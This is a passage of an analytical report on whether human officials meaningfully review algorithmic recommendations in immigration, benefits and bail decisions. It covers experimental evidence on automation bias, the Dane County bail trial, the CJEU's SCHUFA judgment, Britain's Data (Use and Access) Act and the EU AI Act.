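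The ICO accepted all this, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. It read the withheld passages and concluded that publishing them would be likely to help people evade immigration controls. That decision did not require it to find out how often staff reject recommendations or how long they spend on each one. The absence of a target for acceptances is some reassurance, but Privacy International was worried about backlogs, which can tempt staff to accept recommendations quickly even without a target.

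The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can stay in Britain. The Home Office replied that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and only proposes which case a caseworker should take up next. Both accounts may be true if the software proposes that somebody review a person's bail conditions without proposing what they should be. But the Home Office also told the ICO that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate", which goes further than agreeing that a case should come next. The ICO did not think the documents pointed to a broader use.

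The Home Office says it checks its data and rules for accuracy once a year using random samples. This appears to test the rules but not whether officials were right to accept the resulting recommendations. Privacy International says officials' records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If IPIC draws on the same records, these errors will make both the recommendation and the official's check of it wrong.

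According to Computer Weekly, Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025 that IPIC and a second tool, used in reviewing electronic monitoring, break privacy law. Unlike the earlier complaint, this one is about how the Home Office uses people's data. IPIC sorts cases into accepted, rejected and on hold, and displays the number in each, so the Home Office must be able to calculate a rejection rate. That figure would be useful to the argument, but the Home Office does not appear to have published it.

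### Asking for reasons only when people disagree

There is a decent case for asking officials to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. The department needs those reasons to find out which rules are bad. Having to explain may also discourage overrides made on a whim, and the Swedish evidence suggests that many overrides do no good.

The size of the obstacle depends on the form. Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations a day and thinks ten are wrong. Rejecting those ten takes her 50 minutes if each needs a five-minute written explanation, but less than two minutes if each needs a ten-second tick. The Home Office's checklist is much better in this respect, although a tick is also easy to make without thinking and gives managers less information.

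Requiring staff to explain corrections in writing also burdens them most when the software is least accurate. Had the DWP demanded an explanation for every corrected medical code, staff using the first version would have had to write one for two claims out of three, and some would surely have left wrong codes such as "Coma" in place.

The practical effect of such requirements is unclear. Under similar rules, overrides were rare in Poland but common in Sweden and Allegheny County. None of these agencies appears to have run the same tool with and without the requirement, a comparison needed to isolate its effect.

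The effect on the records is clearer. A manager can review the reasons for rejections, but officials record no reasons for acceptances. In immigration enforcement, reasons matter more for acceptances, because wrongly accepting a recommendation may lead to action against somebody that should never have happened, while wrongly rejecting one may only lose the Home Office some time. An agency could instead ask for reasons on one acceptance in ten, chosen at random after the official has accepted the recommendation. She would have to explain only a few a day, but would have an incentive to read every file because she could not know which ones would be chosen.

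## Experiments and court data on whether reviewers improve risk scores

Agency records rarely show what an official would have decided without the software. Experimenters can find out, because they choose who sees which advice. They have mostly tested whether human reviewers show automation bias or selective adherence.

### Advice that fits what people already think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested both worries in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If people trust machines too readily, those who read that it came from an algorithm should have followed it more often, but they did not.

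The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this test and varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who also showed no automation bias and, this time, no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no civil servants from before the scandal to compare. Officials may instead be less prejudiced than the public, or more careful when answering a survey about ethnicity just after a cabinet has resigned over the scandal. If the scandal was the reason,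 the effect could wear off.

The finding of no automation bias is also narrow. People did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, but they may defer too much to both. A claimant who loses her benefit because a clerk trusted a wrong prediction is harmed just as much if the clerk would also have trusted a doctor's wrong letter.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a related experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area after each crime. Each time, they saw a map with two possible positions, and mock software recommended one. The researchers had already interviewed officers to learn which position most would choose. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because these robbers usually escape in fast cars. The software randomly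 recommended either the position officers would expect or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Average trust was about 5.3 when the software recommended the expected position and 4.9 when it recommended the other, a statistically significant difference. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28 per cent higher odds of following the recommendation, although this result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

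Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not blindly trust such software and that they follow it when it confirms what they already thought, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. A gap of 0.4 points is small, and the average of 4.9 for unexpected advice is still above the middle of the scale. They also tested the effect of fit on compliance only indirectly, by checking whether a good fit raised trust and whether trust went with compliance.

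The researchers also included a group of officers who got no recommendation, but dropped it from the analysis because it did not help test any of their preregistered hypotheses. That group could have shown how many people would have chosen each position unaided, and therefore how many changed their minds because of the software.

### Lay people with pretrial and loan scores

In the United States, Ben Green and Yiling Chen have run a series of experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score.

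Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate their own predictions were, or how accurate the score was. They were also 36.4 per cent more likely to go above the score for Black defendants than for white defendants, and 21.5 per cent less likely to go below it. These are relative differences, so if participants had gone above the score for 20 of every 100 white defendants, they would have done so for about 27 of every 100 Black defendants.

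Reviewers in the laboratory added a racial gap that an overall override rate would not show. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff narrowed the gap that the software alone would have produced, so the laboratory result does not necessarily apply to people who do the job.

In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) added a loan task and set three standards. People should predict more accurately with the score than without it. They should know how good the score is and rely on it accordingly. They should also respond to it in the same way whatever the race of the person being scored. The researchers tested several ways of presenting the score, and participants consistently met only the accuracy standard. Under no presentation did they rely on the score more when it was performing well.

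Both experiments asked for predictions, but caseworkers make decisions, and a better prediction need not lead to a better decision. Green and Chen tested this in 2021 with 2,140 lay participants, some deciding whether to release defendants and others whether to approve government loans. In the loan task, seeing a risk score made people more averse to risk, and they gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. In the pretrial task, it made them react more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent.

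The pretrial change is small, but the loan result is a problem for an agency. Suppose an official thinks an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting and would normally approve the loan, because the programme exists to help people whom banks turn away. If she now sees "20 per cent" on the screen and refuses, she has learned nothing new about the applicant. The score has made avoiding defaults more prominent than the programme's other purposes. The legislature did not vote for that change, and accuracy statistics would not reveal it.

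### Professionals and discriminatory recommendations

Lay people might be worse than professionals at noticing unfair advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending choices with the help of software. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

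Participants were equally likely to follow the advice of a fair system and a discriminatory one, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. When the system was fair, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own biases still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that they needed guidance on when to override the system.

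These reviewers are not entirely to blame, because discrimination is hard to see in a single file. If software prefers a man to a similar woman because he has slightly more experience, a reviewer has no reason to object. The pattern appears only if someone compares hundreds of recommendations and notices that the software gives experience less weight when women have more of it. Even a conscientious reviewer can't easily do this while handling cases one by one. Rotterdam's investigators had the same difficulty, since they did not even know which cases the software had chosen.

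### Better software and worse reviewers

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gives some reason to doubt that an agency whose reviewers add little would make better final decisions by buying more accurate software. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications. Some recruiters had software that was right 85 per cent of the time, some had software that was right 75 per cent of the time, and some had none.

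Recruiters with the better software spent less time and effort on each application. In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) worked out the recruiters' accuracy from the tables in Dell'Acqua's unpublished paper.

| Recruiters' help | Accuracy of the software alone | Accuracy of the recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker software | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better software | 85% | 74.4% |

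The ten-point improvement in the software therefore did not improve the decisions. Recruiters with good software would have scored 85 per cent if they had followed it blindly, as the usual summary says they did. They scored 74.4, so they must have overruled at least 10.6 correct recommendations in every 100, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. They seem to have put in less effort while still overruling the software, which may be the worst combination.

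Collins doubts that the result would replicate. The researcher described the two versions in different words, such as "very well" and "well", so nobody can tell which difference affected the recruiters. The main measure of decision quality was the recruiters' confidence, and the result for it only just reached significance. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) similarly reports that people in his experiments who were given direct answers came to rely on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors when the software went wrong. His article is an opinion piece that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it adds only a little evidence.

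Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination usually did worse than the software alone when the software was better than the people, but it did better than either alone when the people were better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, add that the average loss did not appear among the experiments from 2022 and 2023. On this evidence, human reviewers are most useful where they outperform the software, and agencies have the least reason to buy software for those tasks.

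### What lay samples and invented cases leave out

These experiments remove the best reason for having a human reviewer, which is that the reviewer may know something the software doesn't. Participants read a profile with a handful of facts, nearly all of which the software could use too. They can't question a caller or talk to a colleague who remembers the family. The Allegheny screener who overrode a score because she knew the father was in jail was using a fact the score did not include. Mechanical Turk participants could not have had such a fact, so Green and Chen's finding that people do worse than the score applies to people with no extra knowledge.

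Other differences make people look better in experiments than they would in an office. Participants judge a few dozen cases, know that their judgment is being studied, and have no queue, shouting clients or manager counting completed files. Researchers also tend to make the software wrong fairly often, because they need enough errors to analyse. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias has mainly appeared in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation, while front-line officials' use of automation is still new. Police officers who see three recommendations in an online survey have had no time to become complacent.

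It is therefore unclear whether experiments exaggerate or understate how badly caseworkers review software output. Professionals are better test subjects than lay people, but the Dutch civil servants and European bankers judged fictional people, so nobody lost a job or a benefit because of their decisions.

### How many judges beat the algorithm

Bail hearings are closer to casework. American judges decide whom to release before trial, often with a risk score in front of them, and the courts record what released defendants do next. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They used the differences between judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone. Rambjer later used the same method to find that 20 per cent of Swedish employment officers did better than the software.

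They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have and less likely to overreact to striking events. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang call this evidence only suggestive.

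On these results, an agency that abolished overrides would improve its decisions on average but lose the benefit of its best reviewers' judgment. If it let everyone override, most of the overrides would do no good. It could let only the good reviewers override, but to identify them it needs a clear outcome and many cases per person. A court may have both, but many benefits offices lack a clear outcome. A reviewer who did well on last year's cases may also have been lucky.

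### A trial with a real judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomised trial in the county court of Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers believed it was the first real-world randomised test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases. Decades earlier, experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines.

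The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about a person's criminal history. It rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit for release.

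Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge saw the score in a random half of them. The researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, so they also know how often the judge's decision differed from it when the judge had not seen the score. The percentages below come from their counts.

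| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the software three times out of four when shown the score, but would have agreed 70 per cent of the time without it, so the score accounts for only about 6 points of the agreement. An auditor with only the second column could mistake this agreement for heavy reliance. Even with the score, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The total amount of cash bail barely changed, because the score shifted it slightly from one group of people to another.

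It is hard to tell whether this shift made the decisions better, because nobody knows what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this selective labels problem by comparing the two halves of the trial. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, N of whom would behave well if given a signature bond. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves.

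Suppose that, without the score, the judge gives 750 people a signature bond, and 600 of them behave well while 150 do not. With the score, the judge again gives 750 people a signature bond, but 620 behave well and 130 do not. Mistaken signature bonds fall by 20. If N is the number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, the number given cash bail needlessly also falls by 20, from N − 600 to N − 620. The judge therefore makes 40 fewer mistakes, whatever the value of N.

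In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and the estimates were fairly precise. The researchers also did not find that the judge had become better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

They could also estimate a range for how the formula would have done alone, but not an exact figure, because it would have given signature bonds to some people on whom the judge imposed cash bail, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved. Even so, the formula alone would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, and it made significantly more errors overall when the outcome was new violent crime.

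The result appears to contradict Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that the algorithm beat most judges. This is probably partly because the Dane County formula was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. Only 5 per cent of people went on to commit a new violent crime, so by that measure a formula that recommends bail for 36 per cent will make many needless recommendations, even if it ranks people well. A more lenient cut-off might have closed much of the gap. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested the ranking alone by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people.

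The trial also provides little evidence about judges in general, because Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding with and without the score, and that judge may have been unusually good. The judge may also have learned from the scores shown in half of the cases and applied the lesson to the others, which would make the effect look smaller. The researchers present their figures as an illustration of the method because the data are interim. Still, the small effect is typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how the response differs between judges.

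### A recommendation as cover

A judge might follow a recommendation without agreeing with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others, so she could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent.

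Albright explains her results by judges' concern about blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is public, but a judge who followed an official recommendation can point to it and be blamed less. Albright did not observe anyone being blamed or excused, and describes her results as consistent with this explanation rather than as proof of it.

If the account is right, a recommendation's effect should depend on which decision is already safe for the official. A recommendation to release someone gives a judge cover for taking a risk, but one to detain him gives her little because detention was already the safe choice. Benefits officials face a similar imbalance, because an auditor can find a payment that should not have gone out, but a wrongful refusal goes unnoticed if the claimant does not appeal. By this reasoning, software that recommends granting benefits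 would change more decisions than software that recommends refusing them, although nobody seems to have tested this on benefits staff.

### Do explanations help?

In the police experiment, officers did not trust recommendations significantly more when the software explained them, and the explanations did not make advice they disagreed with more acceptable. Officers did notice that the explained recommendations were more detailed. The explanation for the position near the motorway, for example, was that robbers often flee that way.

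*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a predictive-policing experiment in which retired police officers and lay people received explanations as text, pictures or both. Text and pictures together made the retired officers trust the software more but did not improve their decisions. No version produced appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches the quality of the advice. This is worse for an agency than no effect, because staff who trust the software more without getting better at judging it will accept more of its mistakes.

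Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that helps explain these failures. Explanations reduce over-reliance only if using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. A list of the five facts that most influenced a score fails the first condition if the caseworker has to open five records to verify them. The Swedish employment service began showing such a list in 2023, and this evidence suggests the list alone will not improve overrides much.

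### Deciding first, and hearing both sides

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs, one that made people wait for the advice and one that made them ask for it. In their study of 199 participants, people using these designs relied less on wrong advice than people who simply got the advice with an explanation. But participants liked these designs least, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. Green and Chen also asked for a prediction before showing the score, but their participants still could not tell when to rely on the score.

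The child-welfare trials show the drawback of this remedy. Douglas County told its teams to assess each report before looking at the score, and the score then had almost no effect. People who have already committed to a judgment are less swayed by advice, whether it is good or bad.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 participants difficult questions with two possible answers, and let them discuss each one with a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time. To make people consider the alternative, they had half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

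Those two findings are compatible because the model was usually right. If reading both sides raised accuracy by 15 points on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, a loss of 5 points on the rest would cancel the gain. With software that is right 95 per cent of the time, the gain on its mistakes would have to be 19 times as large as the loss elsewhere to offset it. So the better the software, the harder it is for a remedy that makes people doubt it to do more good than harm, unless the agency considers some mistakes much worse than others. Many agencies should, since wrongly stopping a family's income does more harm than wrongly paying it for another month.

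### Training and accountability

Agencies often promise training, but telling people that software makes mistakes does not seem to be enough. Participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues knew that the model was usually but not always right. In a second experiment, they could check its answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. One group also received the model's own guidance on how to check them, but this had no overall benefit.

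Green and Chen tested a form of practice with feedback, a more promising kind of training, by showing participants the true outcome after each prediction. Participants still did not learn to judge the score's accuracy. Caseworkers usually get much less feedback, and a hotline worker who screens out a call, for example, may never hear about the family again.

Accountability has better laboratory support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias fell when people had to answer to others for their decisions, and they suggest that this matters for judges and other officials in the public eye. Albright's results complicate that suggestion. A judge who expects to answer for a disaster has reason to check the file carefully, but also to follow the software's recommendation, because that is easier to defend.

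How officials use a tool probably depends on what they have to answer for. If they must explain after a mistake why they ignored the tool, following it is the safe course, as the Allegheny supervisors who worried about their monthly override figures understood. Following it gives no protection if they must instead explain what they checked. Recchia and colleagues also tested paying some participants for accurate answers, but this requires a known right answer, which most benefit decisions lack.

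Spatola recommends that agencies test whether staff still notice errors after long use of a decision aid. An agency could measure this directly by occasionally planting a recommendation it knows to be wrong and seeing who accepts it. The agency would have to catch each planted case before it affected a claimant, and staff would need to know that such tests happen.

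## When the law treats a human sign-off as real

Whether officials really check what software proposes also has legal consequences. In the European Union and Britain, stricter rules apply to decisions that software makes alone than to those a person makes with its help. Agencies therefore have an incentive to claim that a person decided. Judges and regulators test that claim by looking for meaningful human involvement, which means that the person had the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

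### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A benefits office would normally need the last of these exceptions. Read literally, "solely" would let any organisation avoid the article by having a clerk sign each decision.

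The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

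The Court read Article 22 as applying when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On effects, the German court had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and refuse the loan in almost all cases where it is too low. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the automated decision, although someone at the bank formally decided later.

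The Court treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision, before anyone at the bank was involved, and did not examine how carefully bank staff read applications. It reasoned that otherwise OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

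### A benefits office that nearly always agrees

Suppose software at a benefits office recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applications, and officials refuse 194 of them. They also refuse 80 of the 800 that it recommends granting. The overall override rate is 8.6 per cent, but the finding in SCHUFA concerned decisions that follow a bad score. A claimant's lawyer would therefore point to the 200 proposed refusals, of which officials overrode only 3 per cent. If a court concluded that officials draw strongly on the recommendation, it could treat the recommendation itself as the automated decision. The office would then need a law that authorises such decisions and protects claimants.

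It is uncertain whether the judgment covers an agency that runs its own software. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, whereas such an agency can explain its own recommendations. But if the reasoning applied only between organisations, an agency could avoid it by keeping the software in-house. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cited the judgment in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which advised the government on using software to select tax returns and benefit claims for checks.

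Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, points out that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. A court would have to make a similar finding about the benefits office, and the override rate would be the obvious evidence. The Polish job centres, whose officers corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles, would have done badly on this test.

But the legal question is whether officials relied on the software, and the rate would not prove that they did, because they might have refused most of the same applicants without it. The CJEU did not need to consider this possibility because the German court had already found that lenders relied on the score.

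A high override rate does not prove meaningful review either, because an official may override 30 per cent of recommendations and sign the other 70 per cent unread. Article 22 protects each person, so careful review of other people's files is no defence against a claim from someone whose file nobody opened.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Under the law, their decisions might then count as solely automated. This is a sensible use of the override rate, because an office with a low rate has to produce other evidence of checking, which it can do if it keeps good records.

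### What Dutch officials must understand

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that human intervention must come after the software selects a case and before the selection affects the person. The official must be able to judge whether the software correctly selected the case. To do that, she must know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. The agency must also be able to account for this, so that the person can challenge it in court.

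Several arrangements described earlier would not meet this standard. The Dutch tax authority suspended childcare payments before an official looked at the file, and did not tell the official why the file had scored highly. Allegheny County, which EU law does not cover, deliberately withheld much of the information about the model from screeners.

Rotterdam's case is harder. Its income consultants did not know how a person had been selected, so they could not judge whether the selection was justified. The city could reply that the selection only determined whose file the consultant reviewed, and that she decided about the benefit from scratch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts part of that argument, because it thinks an ordinary, foreseeable check does not usually affect someone significantly, even if it takes time. But it mentions more serious consequences, such as an unannounced home visit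 prompted only by automated selection, repeated intrusive investigations, and the sharing of risk labels with other agencies.

Human involvement would sometimes add nothing to a decision. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that do not rest on profiling, and the government gave child benefit as an example, because the rules leave officials little discretion.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority followed its advice with general guidance. In the consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), it noted that the few precedents from the CJEU and national courts do not make it easier to say when intervention is meaningful. The final version, published in July 2025, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*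 (2025). An official who only confirms that the software added up its inputs correctly would not meet this requirement.

The authority has shown that it will impose large fines under Article 22, though not yet for rubber-stamping. In August 2026 it fined Uber about €825 million, partly because the company's software had suspended drivers without giving them a proper chance to challenge the suspension. Uber replied that people are now involved in such decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). A rubber-stamping case would have to settle whether their involvement is meaningful.

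### Britain's statutory test

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

The same section made solely automated decisions easier to take. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", in force since 5 February 2026. Tight restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. For most other decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person review it if they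 ask.

These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If an official signs a refusal without reading it and the office can pass off the signature as real involvement, the claimant has less protection under this part of the law than if software had openly refused her. She may still be able to appeal, but she loses the right to know that software effectively decided her claim. A lax test of involvement would give agencies a reason to add a nominal reviewer.

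With Parliament's approval, ministers can declare that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out sham reviews, or to approve a procedure that officials rush through in practice.

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If an official always clicked "accept", her decisions would not count as entirely automated, because she could have clicked "reject". The Home Office's immigration tool offers the same choice, but ordinary data protection law and the rules for law enforcement both require meaningful involvement, so a "reject" button alone is not enough.

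In draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists what a reviewer should do and be. She should

- assess the decision at a point where her review can affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

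She should do this for every decision. Spot checks do not count, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the software or entering the data does not count either. The Polish officers who chose answers to get the profile they wanted had real influence, but under this guidance entering data would not in itself have counted as human involvement.

The ICO also expects organisations to record how the person was involved. A log of who clicked "accept" would hardly be enough. An official could instead note which document she relied on, whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation.

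The guidance is weaker on what counts as a proper review. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is a human resources manager who warns an employee for lateness after reviewing data from an automatic clock. The example does not describe the review, so a manager who only glanced at a list of names might think she had done the same. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

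The consultation closed in May 2026. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reports that the ICO expected to issue final guidance that summer, and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of "high-risk" systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions. High-risk systems include software that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of what Article 14 calls automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system makes recommendations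 for people to decide on.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed high-risk duties to December 2027, and some to August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to benefits offices.

Awareness is a modest goal, since it did not protect the participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and does not give a hurried official more time. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That duty could do more good if regulators interpreted "support" to include giving overseers enough time.

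### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In a 2022 journal article, he examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that by assuming otherwise, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the results.

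Suppose an agency knows that its software wrongly recommends refusal in one case out of ten. If an official reviews each recommendation, the agency can say that a person checks every case instead of having to defend that error rate. When a claimant loses her income because of a mistake, the agency can blame the official who signed, even though the agency chose the software and set the official's workload.

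Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. Only then could the public and its representatives approve the tool. Spatola makes a related complaint about new American state laws that require human review, warning that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment".

The best reply to Green is that a strict legal test stops agencies from using a nominal human sign-off as cover. After SCHUFA, an agency cannot rely on a signature if its staff follow the software almost every time. The GDPR also places the duty on the organisation, so an agency can't answer a regulator by blaming a caseworker. Abolishing the requirement for human review would not necessarily lead to better tools. Some agencies would automate the decision instead, and in Allegheny County and Dane County the software alone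 would have done worse than people in some respects.

This reply answers the point about blame better than the one about ability. The ICO's criteria cover a reviewer's authority, training and attention, but not whether her changes improve decisions. A court could find that the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang were genuinely involved, even though most of their overrides did no good. Green is therefore right that human involvement cannot justify a bad tool. That is a reason to add his test of evidence to the legal test, but the legal test should stay because it at least gives claimants a way to challenge a sham review.

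### Override rates and approval times

Under SCHUFA, an agency that suspects its staff follow the software too closely has a reason not to measure how often this happens, because the figure could be used against it. Caputo proposes rules for American agencies that would reverse this incentive. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording a tool's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards. Override rates and approval times are obvious things to include in the monitoring records.

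Approval times can prove that officials did not read the evidence, which override rates can't. Suppose the medical report takes five minutes to read, and half of the 194 refusals that officials approved in the earlier example took less than 30 seconds to approve. Officials cannot have read the report in those 97 cases unless they did so before opening the recommendation. A long approval time is much weaker evidence that an official did read the report, because she may have left the file open while she took a phone call, or left it open deliberately because she knew that someone was timing her.

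A brochure from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, recommends analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject the software's output, and being able to stop the processing if it risks breaking the law. The reasons are essential because many Swedish overrides simply applied a rule that the software had missed.

Monitoring can also discourage overrides. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system, but Allegheny's staff felt pressure merely because managers discussed the monthly figures. An agency could reduce that pressure by reporting rates for whole teams and treating an unusually low rate as a reason to reread a sample of files. It would also have to restart the count when the software changes, because the override rate for a tool that was usually wrong, like the DWP's first medical-matching tool, is a poor guide to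 how staff check its replacement.

These measures suit recommendations that an official accepts or rejects. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations responding to the Dutch consultation asked what to do about other kinds of output, including text. A log of acceptances and rejections has no good category for a drafted refusal that an official edits and then signs.

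## Draft decisions written by software in benefits offices and courts

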